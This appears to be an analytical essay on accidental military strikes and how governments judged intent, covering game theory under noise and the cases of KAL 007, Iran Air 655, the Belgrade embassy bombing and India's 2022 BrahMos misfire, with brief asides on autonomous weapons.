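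Tit for tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won a computer tournament of 14 strategies in 1980, but it handles errors badly. Suppose two players both use it and A defects by accident. In the next round B retaliates, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. Then A retaliates while B cooperates, and they keep alternating until another error occurs. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second error may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If rare errors keep happening, the long-run average falls to 2.25, the same as if both players chose by tossing coins.

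With these payoffs, a generous version of tit for tat forgives a defection one time in three. A player who defects once gains 2 points, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the other player retaliates and the defector cooperates in that round, the defector loses 3 points. Retaliating two times in three makes the average loss 2 points, which cancels the gain. If the other player forgave more often, a player could gain by defecting.

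When both players are generous, an accidental defection brings a retaliation with probability 2/3, a retaliation for that one with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is

2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + ... = 2.

The number of retaliations varies a good deal around the average. One error in three brings none, but about 13 per cent bring five or more.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared this strategy with others in tournaments and simulations. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to noise. Once the others had adapted, a contrite version of tit for tat restored cooperation faster. A contrite player that defects by accident accepts the other's retaliation without hitting back, so the exchange ends after one round of punishment. Contrition requires the player to know that it made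 the error. In 1983 the crew did not know that the plane was off course, and according to American officials neither did the military radar stations in Alaska. The owner of an autonomous weapon could be contrite only if it could quickly tell from its own records that the weapon had misfired.

Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the strategies that do best under noise are the most forgiving, but that they are also easier to exploit. Au and Nau's *Accident or Intention* describes a way to detect whether an anomaly in a player's behaviour is noise. An anomaly stands out only against a known pattern, so a predictable player's accidents should be easier to recognise. This did not help over Kamchatka, because the airliner's accidental intrusion resembled the known pattern of US reconnaissance flights.

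The model leaves out much that mattered in 1983. Every defection is the same size, but a government can respond with anything from a protest to an airstrike. The two players cannot explain themselves, and there is no third party such as South Korea, whose aircraft it was. Random errors can also turn a hostile move into a friendly one, whereas both misreadings in 1983 made the other side look worse. The game continues after any number of defections, but a nuclear war would end it. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) discusses extensions that add social networks, alternating moves and hostages offered as a guarantee of good conduct.

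### Sanctions and safety measures

The United States did not respond with force. Reagan kept a ban on flights by Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, and refused to renew an agreement on transport cooperation, but American negotiators returned to the arms control talks in Geneva. Relations were still bitter. In *KAL Affair's Impact on US-Soviet Relations*, Bosworth sent Shultz an analysis by State Department specialists who thought the Soviet leadership faced its most serious foreign policy crisis since Brezhnev's death. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, implied that his country would shoot down a plane in the same circumstances again.

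American restraint is weak evidence that a government can hold back even when it believes an attack was deliberate, because intelligence officials had already told the US government that the Soviets probably misidentified the aircraft. Also, most of the dead were not American, and the airliner belonged to an ally.

Governments did more to prevent a repeat. ICAO's member states tightened the rules for intercepting civil aircraft. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in 1985, and a year later a dedicated voice line linked air traffic controllers in Anchorage, Khabarovsk and Tokyo. The line alone might not have saved flight 007, because controllers in Anchorage had position reports that put the airliner on its route. If Soviet controllers had called, Anchorage would probably have told them, in good faith but wrongly, that it was on course. The United States also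 fed military radar data to Anchorage and made navigation cross-checks mandatory, which would have helped controllers give the right answer.

On 16 September 1983, Reagan directed that the GPS satellite navigation system be made free for civilian use once it was ready, according to MiGFlug's *The Night Flight 007 Never Came Home*, an article on a commercial aviation site. Satellite navigation is more accurate than an INS, but the crew's instruments already showed the error and they did not look. ICAO recommended simpler measures in 1993. Crews should check that the INS had taken over before they flew out over the ocean, and airlines should consider fitting a light to show when the autopilot was only holding a heading.

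## Iran Air flight 655 and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 3 July 1988, less than five years after President Reagan accused the Soviets of knowingly shooting down an airliner, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called both strikes mistakes and published detailed explanations. Iran and China called them deliberate, but neither government openly used force in return.

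### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980 and were attacking shipping in the Gulf, where American warships escorted tankers. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit one of those warships, the USS Stark. The Navy's inquiry into flight 655, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), opens with a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe explains that after the Stark attack, commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Iraq's mistake had therefore made American captains more willing to fire on any country's aircraft.

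By July 1988 the crew of the Vincennes had further reasons to be nervous. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. On the morning of 3 July Iranian gunboats fired at the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on the boats at 06:43 Universal Time. Four minutes later flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

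The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, display screens and missiles. Its tapes recorded the radar's measurements and many operators' button presses, so investigators could compare the recordings with the crew's testimony.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact 47 nautical miles away, sending code 6760 in a mode that airliners use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
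| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Checked the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept sending warnings |
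| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

The crew's first error was to misidentify the aircraft. Only military aircraft use transponder mode II, while civil and military aircraft both use mode III. Flight 655 sent a mode III code throughout. But the officer who identified contacts used a separate receiver, and he had to move its listening area by hand. He set it on the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and did not move it for almost 90 seconds, so it stayed on the airport as the aircraft flew away. Radio signals were travelling unusually far over the water that day. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered. American intelligence linked its code to Iranian F-14s. The word "F-14" spread over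 the ship's voice circuits, and an operator attached it to the contact on a large screen.

After that, nothing the airliner transmitted could have convinced the crew that it was civilian. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator accepted the military signal alongside the civilian one because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. Crowe argued that an attacker might use a civilian code, or fly inside an airline corridor, to disguise itself. The crew also took the airliner's radio silence as a sign of hostility, but Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with his climb, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and one addressed an "Iranian F-14".

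### Why the crew reported a dive

The second error was stranger, because the correct altitude was on the crew's own consoles. A petty officer who passed air contacts to the senior officers began calling out, and by the end shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, when his console would have shown it climbing steadily.

The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to interview the crew. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already sure of what is happening unconsciously bends new information to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had called out the range, which really was falling, and others had taken it for altitude. Three other crew members agreed that the aircraft had descended, though Crowe doubted they had all reached that view independently. Several remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The aircraft did pass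 through that height as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The officer advising Captain Will Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking it because he trusted the people making it. According to General George Crist, the regional commander, the officer could have checked it by glancing at the console in front of him. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude. His forward gun had jammed, and the ship had turned so sharply to aim its other gun that books and equipment fell off the consoles. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of the aircraft.

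A second frigate, the USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Some of her crew took it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca, though the officer in charge of the watch did not remember anyone telling him this. Her captain judged it harmless, partly because it would not pass near his ship and was not emitting fighter radar signals, and turned his attention elsewhere. The Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats, which probably made it easier for her crew to recognize an airliner.

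The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought that the report of a dive may have been decisive. Crowe thought this unlikely because Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile. The Vincennes's crew had accurate measurements but acted on what colleagues told them, unlike a Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003, which trusted a computer's mistaken classification.

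Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no punishment. Crist issued a private letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false report, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. All three reviewers accepted that Iran was partly to blame because it let an airliner fly into a gunfight, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible.

### How Iran read the shootdown

The first American account was wrong on nearly every point that could have distinguished an attack from a mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the airline corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing, at a lower speed, inside the corridor. Crowe seems to have repeated in good faith what the ship reported, since the Vincennes put the speed at 445 knots,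 about 512 miles an hour. But the Pentagon did not publish the correction until 19 August, almost seven weeks later.

The ship's position was also disputed. Its radio warnings described it as being in international waters, but *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), published by ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, states that it was pursuing gunboats in Iranian territorial waters.

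Iran's government holds that the shootdown was intentional. According to the Iran Times (2014), Ali Khamenei, by then supreme leader, said the proof was that the captain had never stood trial. Iran also insisted that the ship's radar could tell a small F-14 from a large Airbus. But Fogarty's report found that the radar operators could not judge a contact's size, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Iran was crediting the American system with an ability it did not have. Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655* instead describes the Iranian government's position as a charge that the United States had acted recklessly and broken international law, which a state can allege without proving that anyone meant to kill civilians.

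The private beliefs of Iranian leaders at the time matter more for the argument about mistaken retaliation. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, wrote in *The Persian Puzzle* (2004) that Tehran assumed the attack was deliberate and took it as a signal that Washington was about to enter the war on Iraq's side. The Iran Times likewise reports that many in the regime saw it as a warning. Both are later accounts by outsiders, but they agree, which makes the claim plausible. The claim also fits the tendency Jervis described to see a rival's accidents as part of a plan.

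### Did it bring the ceasefire?

Two weeks after the shootdown, on 17 July, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution that was almost a year old. Al-Marashi (2025), in *Four Decades of War between Iran and America*, writes that American intervention and the loss of the airliner forced Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, then supreme leader, to accept. Iran's letter of acceptance, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Cites War's 'Unprecedented Dimensions'* (1988), offers some support, since it cites the 290 deaths as evidence that the war had begun to engulf innocent civilians. But the letter was public, and a government giving up its war aims could more easily announce concern for civilians than defeat.

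The private evidence is mostly about the army. In 2006 former president Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani released a letter in which Khomeini explained the decision. According to Bellona (2006), a Norwegian environmental organisation, Khomeini cited a military commander who saw no chance of victory for five years and said that even then Iran would need 2,500 tanks and 300 fighter planes. *The Khomeini letter*, an article on the same correspondence, identifies the commander as Mohsen Rezai, head of the Revolutionary Guards.

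Accounts of who decided also conflict. Khomeini told Iranians that he could not give the reasons and had accepted his officials' recommendation (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Rafsanjani said on television that Khomeini had made the decision personally (NZPA-Reuter, *Decision made by Khomeiny*). The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, an Israeli research centre, relays a media report that Khomeini had first summoned forty senior officials to an eight-hour meeting. IranWire writes that until then he had meant to keep fighting.

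The shootdown probably hastened Iran's decision to accept a ceasefire, which defeats on the ground had already made likely. In a review of its forecasts, the CIA noted that some analysts had argued in May and June, before the shootdown, that Tehran was ready to talk if the other side addressed its conditions. Most others had thought that only a threat to the regime's survival would bring Iran to negotiate, and the prospect of American entry into the war would have been such a threat.

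If Pollack is right, Iran became more willing to stop fighting because it mistakenly believed the strike was deliberate. This weakens the assumption that a state is more likely to use force if it believes it was attacked on purpose. That may be true between equals, but a much weaker state can instead look for a way out.

Iran instead sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments told the court in August 1994 that they were negotiating, and they settled on 9 February 1996, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million. The heirs of 248 Iranian victims received $61.8 million of this, or about $249,000 per victim. The rest was for separate financial disputes, including money from old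 bank accounts, as an award by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) shows. The United States expressed "deep regret" in the agreement but admitted no fault, and the agreement cannot be used as a precedent.

### The wrong building in Belgrade

The people who chose the target in Belgrade had weeks to decide, unlike the Vincennes's crew, who had minutes. In March 1999 American intelligence officers proposed bombing the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the army. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave Congress the official account of what followed.

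The CIA had the directorate's street address but needed coordinates to bomb it. In mid-April an intelligence officer consulted two commercial maps and one American government map, none of which showed the directorate or the Chinese embassy at its new location. He then estimated the directorate's position with a method that soldiers learn for locating distant objects from a map. The method gives only an approximate position, and the building he chose was the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the directorate.

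Several checks should have caught the mistake. Officials searched databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the coordinates, but every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. American diplomats had visited the new building, and a 1997 intelligence report had given its correct address, but nobody had updated the databases. Satellite pictures of the building showed no flag or seal.

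The military's review was circular because European Command and the Joint Staff checked the target's coordinates against a database into which an analyst had entered those same coordinates. Participants in three CIA meetings had considered the target without asking how the officer had found it. The file sent to the military didn't warn that the location was an estimate, so each later reviewer took it as established.

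One CIA officer, who had no role in choosing targets, remembered that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned the Naples headquarters running the campaign. He found more evidence that evening but left for training before he could pass it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the bombing was due that night and telephoned again, but the aircraft was on its way. The officers in Naples understood him to mean that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters but was still a legitimate target. Nobody in these conversations suggested that the building was an embassy.

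The House intelligence committee interviewed the officer and the people who took his calls. Its chairman, Porter Goss, said the evidence pointed to simple miscommunication, but its senior Democrat, Julian Dixon, said significant disputes remained about what people had said and done. Dixon also thought a mistake made over weeks of planning deserved less sympathy than one made by a pilot under fire.

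### China's response

William Cohen, the defence secretary, and Tenet announced the error within a day. They said the embassy was certainly not the intended target (Cohen and Tenet, 1999, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). President Clinton apologised publicly. The Chinese government called the bombing a "barbarian act", according to Intel Today's *On This Day* (2022). Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing and burned the consul general's residence in Chengdu. China suspended military contacts with the United States and talks on arms control and human rights.

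In June Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, flew to Beijing to explain step by step how the bombing had happened. The Chinese foreign ministry told him that the explanation was unconvincing and that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake. In his presentation, which the State Department published as *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Pickering, 1999), he also offered immediate payments to the injured and to the families of the dead. He called payment for the building more complicated, because demonstrators had damaged American missions in China. In July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to the missions.

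The most serious allegation that the bombing was deliberate came from the Western press. In October 1999 Britain's Observer and Denmark's Politiken, citing unnamed NATO officers, reported that NATO had targeted the embassy because it was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, called the story "balderdash", and Britain's foreign secretary, Robin Cook, said there was no evidence for it. In April 2000 a New York Times investigation found no evidence of a deliberate strike, though it described more blunders than Washington had admitted. That month the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

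The evidence for an accident is strong. A congressional committee and a newspaper investigated separately and found no plot, and the officer's calls to Naples show that people inside the system were unsure which building they had marked. However, the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999) reports that this was the only target the CIA picked in the entire campaign, a fact that was bound to look bad in Beijing.

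### Why precision made the excuse harder to believe

When a government says an attack was an accident, the victim judges the claim partly by that government's record. If its forces are known for hitting what they aim at, a mistake seems unlikely and the victim is more inclined to suspect intent. The victim also considers motive. NATO had little obvious reason to bomb the embassy of China, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, whereas Iran had been fighting American ships in the spring before flight 655 was shot down, so it could more easily see a motive.

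Tenet saw part of this problem when he told Congress that the ability to strike precisely had created the impression that sensitive sites could be safe during a war. He also tried to excuse the bombing by pointing out that allied aircraft had flown thousands of sorties with very few errors, but a suspicious listener could ask why one of those few errors had hit the Chinese embassy. A similar question came up about Aegis in 1988, when Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* asked how such a complex network of radar and computers could have mistaken an airliner for a fighter.

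In both cases the advanced equipment worked. Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly, and the bombs hit the building they were aimed at. The failures were in databases, reviews and conversations that outsiders could not see. A victim who judges a military by its hardware will tend to underestimate how often it makes mistakes. An autonomous weapon could cause the same confusion if it navigated perfectly but chose the wrong kind of target, because the wreckage would show how accurate it was but not why it attacked.

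Neither case isolates the effect of reputation. Iran and the United States were enemies, the first Pentagon account was false, and nobody was punished, any of which could have made Iranians suspicious. The Chinese case is better evidence because China rejected the American explanation despite its consistency and a presidential apology, but many Chinese already opposed the NATO campaign. Victims can also rule out a mistake without relying on the attacker's record of precision, as Reagan did with the Soviet pilot in 1983.

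### Why neither government used open force

Iran had few forces available for retaliation. On 18 April 1988, after an Iranian mine had damaged an American frigate, US forces sank or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile patrol boat in one day. Iraq was advancing on land and bombing Iranian oil facilities. Retaliating against the US Navy would have risked the wider war that Iranian leaders apparently feared. Covert revenge is harder to rule out. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, investigators at first suspected that Iran had paid a Palestinian group to avenge flight 655, but a Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer.

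China was much stronger, but it had no forces near Yugoslavia, and an attack on American forces elsewhere could have started a war between nuclear powers over three deaths. It was also negotiating to join the World Trade Organization and reached an agreement with Washington that November. In June, a month after the bombing, China abstained from the Security Council vote on the resolution that set the terms for postwar Kosovo, which it could have vetoed. The suspended talks, the protests and the demand for compensation let the government show anger with much less risk than fighting.

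These explanations for restraint are inferences from each government's circumstances. Khomeini's letter comes closest to a direct statement of motives, but it concerns the war with Iraq, not the airliner. Chinese leaders publicly rejected the American explanation, but that does not show what President Jiang Zemin and his colleagues believed in private. They could have thought the bombing was deliberate and decided that a fight was not worth it, or suspected an accident and found the accusation useful in bargaining. Either belief would be consistent with the suspended talks and the settlement.

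## India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without exploding near Mian Channu, a town in Punjab province. India later said it had launched the missile by accident. Pakistan did not retaliate, though it has its own cruise missiles and a long border with India, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Iran and China, by contrast, had little means of striking back at the Americans where they had been hit.

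Most accounts identify the missile as a BrahMos, a supersonic weapon that India developed with Russia. People choose its target before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But India did not intend the flight, and Pakistan had to judge it from the little it could observe.

### Seven minutes of flight

Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, briefed reporters the next day. According to Dawn's *'India to explain what happened in Mian Channu,' says DG ISPR* (2022), he said the air force had detected a fast object inside India at 6:43 p.m., which suddenly turned towards Pakistan and fell at 6:50. It crossed 124 kilometres of Pakistani territory in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, or about 2,000 kilometres an hour. It flew at 40,000 feet, while airliners in the area were between 35,000 and 42,000 feet. Iftikhar called it "certainly unarmed" and said that it had damaged civilian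 property but killed nobody, and that there was no sensitive installation in Mian Channu. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) mentions a damaged wall in a residential area, while The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, says the missile landed in an open field.

Pakistan traced the launch to the area of Sirsa, in the Indian state of Haryana. The Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani institute, describes a flight of 70 to 80 kilometres inside India before a sharp turn to the northwest. In ThePrint's *Missile accidentally fired 'during inspection' at secret IAF base, Pakistan 'didn't track'*, unnamed Indian officials said the missile had left a secret air force base, not Sirsa, and had never veered off course. They also argued that Pakistan would not have waited more than 24 hours to speak if it had tracked the missile from launch.

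Each side had a reason to slant its account, since Pakistan wanted to show that its air defences had detected the missile and India wanted to show that they had not. Pakistan probably did see the last part of the flight, because its figures for the missile's height and time over its territory would be hard to produce without radar. But it may well have been wrong about where the flight began. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) and The Tribune put the launch at or near Ambala, well to the northeast of Sirsa. If those reports are right, Pakistani operators may have mistaken the point where they first saw the missile for its launch site.

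The dispute over the turn affects how much the flight would have looked like an attack to Pakistan. ThePrint's sources said the missile followed the path it would take in a war. If so, only the launch was a mistake, and everything Pakistani radar could see afterwards resembled an attack. In 1995 the Russians could see the Norwegian rocket flying away from Russia, but this missile continued into Pakistan until it hit the ground.

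Accounts also differ on why the missile did not explode. ThePrint's sources called it a practice missile, identical to an armed BrahMos but without a warhead. Bloomberg's sources said it did not arm itself because it never reached its intended destination, which suggests that it did carry a warhead. The practice missile explanation is simpler and fits what Pakistan said after examining the crash, but India's later court filings refer to a "combat missile".

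### India's changing explanation

India made no public statement for two days. On 11 March, a day after Iftikhar's briefing, its defence ministry said that "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had led to the accidental firing (The Wire, *India Expresses Deep Regret Over Accidental Firing of Missile at Pakistan*, 2022). The ministry ordered an inquiry. On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the release was regrettable but that India's missile system was very reliable and its safety procedures were of the highest order (Rediff, 2022).

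On 23 August the air force announced that the inquiry had blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them, as the defence publisher Janes (2022) reported. One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, and the case brought out more detail than India had given Pakistan.

The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) summarises both sides' filings. The air force told the court that the missiles' "combat connectors" had stayed attached to a junction box, and that the crew knew this but failed to stop the mobile launcher's commander from launching. Sharma, the engineering officer, replied that the procedure did not make clear who should disconnect the connectors after a health check, and that his commanding officer had changed the mission without telling him. NDTV describes the event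 as a simulation exercise, so the launcher's commander presumably thought he was rehearsing. In *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2023), the Delhi High Court refused to suspend Sharma's dismissal but let the case proceed. In April 2025 the court postponed the case until September, noting that neither side had filed written submissions.

The first statement, which blamed a technical malfunction, may have been honest, because the inquiry had not yet begun. But it suggested that the missile launched without anybody's command, whereas the court filings describe an officer launching it. A suspicious neighbour would see the later version as closer to a deliberate act. Singh's praise for the system invited the same doubt as Tenet's remark, after the Belgrade bombing, that allied aircraft had made very few errors.

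The day after India's statement, Pakistan's government asked why India had waited to acknowledge the incident until Pakistan announced it. In the Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), it also asked whether India kept missiles primed for launch during maintenance, why this one had not destroyed itself, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling it. It demanded a joint investigation. After the dismissals, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India was blaming individual human error to hide systemic failures.

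Sharma's defence partly supports that complaint, because an ambiguous procedure is a failure of the system. But both he and Pakistan had an obvious interest in making their arguments. According to *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India's irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* (2023), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, India had neither agreed to a joint investigation nor shared its own findings by March 2023.

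India had reasons to refuse a joint investigation even if it had nothing discreditable to hide, because the facts that would best have proved an accident were also military secrets. The missile held the coordinates of possible targets, according to ThePrint's sources, and the base was secret. Foreign investigators would have wanted to see both. Pratidin Time's *Accidental BrahMos Firing Into Pakistan Cost India Rs 24 Cr* reports that India considered the evidence too sensitive even for a court martial of its own officers. The British could reconstruct the Tornado's loss in 2003 because an ally helped them, but Pakistan could not expect such help.

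### The hotline and the agreements

India and Pakistan had a direct line between their directors general of military operations, the officers who run day-to-day operations in each army. When the two countries recommitted to a ceasefire in February 2021, they said they would use it to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". Although a stray missile fits that description, India did not use the line, according to Bloomberg's sources. Air force officials instead worked on shutting down the missile systems to prevent further launches.

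ThePrint's sources claimed that India had told the relevant Pakistani authorities long before Iftikhar's briefing, but they would not say when or at what level. Pakistan denied having heard anything, and without those details the Indian claim is hard to believe. Pakistan could also have called India. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) faults both governments for leaving their several hotlines unused.

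The two states also have an October 2005 agreement that requires each to warn the other before flight-testing a surface-to-surface ballistic missile, a type that follows a high arc after its engine burns out. It does not cover cruise missiles such as BrahMos. After the accidental launch, several analysts wanted to extend the agreement to cruise missiles, but by March 2024 the governments had not done so. According to the Stimson Center, India presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear, and treating them like ballistic missiles would undermine that position. India could also treat the launch as a single lapse, dealt with by dismissing the officers, while a new agreement would have conceded Pakistan's criticism.

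An extended agreement would not have done much on 9 March. The agreement covers tests that a government "intends to undertake", according to the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), and nobody can give advance notice of an accident. An extension might even have made the missile look worse, because Pakistan would have known at once that it was not a scheduled test. Without one, Iftikhar could still remark that tests and trials do take place, although he had received no notice.

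A separate 2007 agreement requires India and Pakistan to tell each other about accidents relating to nuclear weapons. The arrangements for missile tests did not cover the accidental launch, and if the BrahMos is a purely conventional weapon, as India maintains, the 2007 agreement did not either. In its statement of March 2023, Pakistan accused India of violating the UN Charter, the rules on state responsibility and civil aviation rules, but did not name any agreement between the two countries.

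### Why Pakistan held back

India launched a single missile, which did not explode and did little damage. The launch came at a fairly quiet time, while the ceasefire was holding. The Stimson Center notes that Pakistan was preoccupied with its border with Afghanistan and India with its border with China. According to Bloomberg, tensions had been elevated since 2019, when India bombed Pakistani territory, but BusinessLive's *India says missile fired into Pakistan was an accident* (2022) reported that they had eased in recent months.

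Pakistan could not have known that the missile was unarmed, or how little damage it would do, until it landed. While it was in the air, the reassuring facts were that there was only one missile and that the two countries were not in a crisis. Christopher Clary, a South Asia specialist quoted by Bloomberg, thought Pakistani radar might not have detected it at all, and that Pakistan would have had a few minutes at most to coordinate a response. The shortage of time may have helped, because the missile crashed before anyone senior could do much, and afterwards Pakistan had no need to hurry.

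Pakistan had already gone two days without retaliating when India issued its explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused that restraint unless ThePrint's sources were right about an early private message. Pakistan relied on its own evidence, the radar track and the wreckage. India's explanation probably helped keep the dispute diplomatic afterwards, though Pakistan accepted very little of it.

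Iftikhar also avoided the mistake Shultz made in 1983. He said Pakistan was "not claiming anything right now" and would wait for India to respond, so his government had no accusation to defend later. Pakistan mostly alleged incompetence rather than a plan, contrary to what one would expect from Jervis's account of how governments see their rivals. Iftikhar said the incident reflected very poorly on India's technology and procedures. Pakistani officials had reason to favour this explanation, because a bungled launch embarrassed India more than a deliberate one would have and did not oblige Pakistan to respond with force.

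The claim that Pakistan came close to retaliating comes from unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who told Bloomberg that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment indicated that something was amiss. Bloomberg places some of its other sources in India but does not say which country these people came from, and neither army responded to its questions. If the account is true, it is unusually direct evidence that a government is less likely to use force when it doubts that a strike was deliberate.

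Pakistan may have prepared to retaliate, but the public record does not confirm it. Iftikhar said that the air force had "initiated requisite tactical actions", which could mean anything from scrambling fighters to alerting radar crews. Gluck, in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*, noted that Pakistan did not appear to threaten retaliation publicly. An Indian government lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. But he was arguing that the officers deserved dismissal, so he had reason to stress the danger. Pakistan also benefited from the idea that it had shown "exemplary restraint", as its foreign ministry put it.

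### If one fact had been different

The following cases each change one fact about the incident and leave the rest the same. They are reasoning rather than evidence, because nobody can observe what Pakistan would have done in a worse case.

If the missile had carried a live warhead, Pakistan would have lost its best sign of an accident, and Iftikhar could not have calmed the public by calling the missile unarmed. The damage might still have been low, because an explosion in an open field can leave no one dead. There would still have been only one missile, falling in a quiet month on a place of no military value. My guess is that Pakistan would have waited for an explanation, but for hours rather than days.

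If the same unarmed missile had come down in a city such as Multan, its weight and speed alone could have killed people. The lack of a warhead would still have been evidence that India had not planned an attack, but Pakistan's government would have lost much of the freedom to wait that the low damage gave it. The prime minister, Imran Khan, was facing a no-confidence vote at the time. With bereaved families on television, he might have found it politically difficult to be patient, even if he privately believed the launch was an accident.

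A crisis would have harmed Pakistan's reasoning more than either. On 7 May 2025 India launched missile strikes on Pakistan after gunmen had killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days. In such a week, Pakistan could not have taken calm as a sign of an accident, and the other clues would have fit an attack. An unexploded missile would have looked like a dud, a single missile like one more in a series, and a radar track ending in Pakistan would have matched the tracks of the real attacks. Soviet officers made a similar mistake in 1983, when they took a stray airliner for another American spy flight. Pakistani officials would also have had good reason to suspect that an Indian message over the hotline was a trick.

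The most plausible of these changes is a launch of several missiles at once. Sharma told the court that the original briefing was for a mission with one missile, but that an altered mission with three was demonstrated before the launch. The air force's filing refers to connected missiles in the plural, and Bloomberg's sources describe officials rushing to prevent further launches. During the flight, the only reassuring thing Pakistan's radar could show was that the missile was alone. Had there been three, finding them unarmed in fields would probably still have persuaded Pakistan afterwards that the launch was an accident. But for several minutes its commanders would have seen a salvo heading into Pakistan on radar, with no way to tell that the missiles were unarmed.

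## Stray drones in Poland and Latvia, 2025 and 2026

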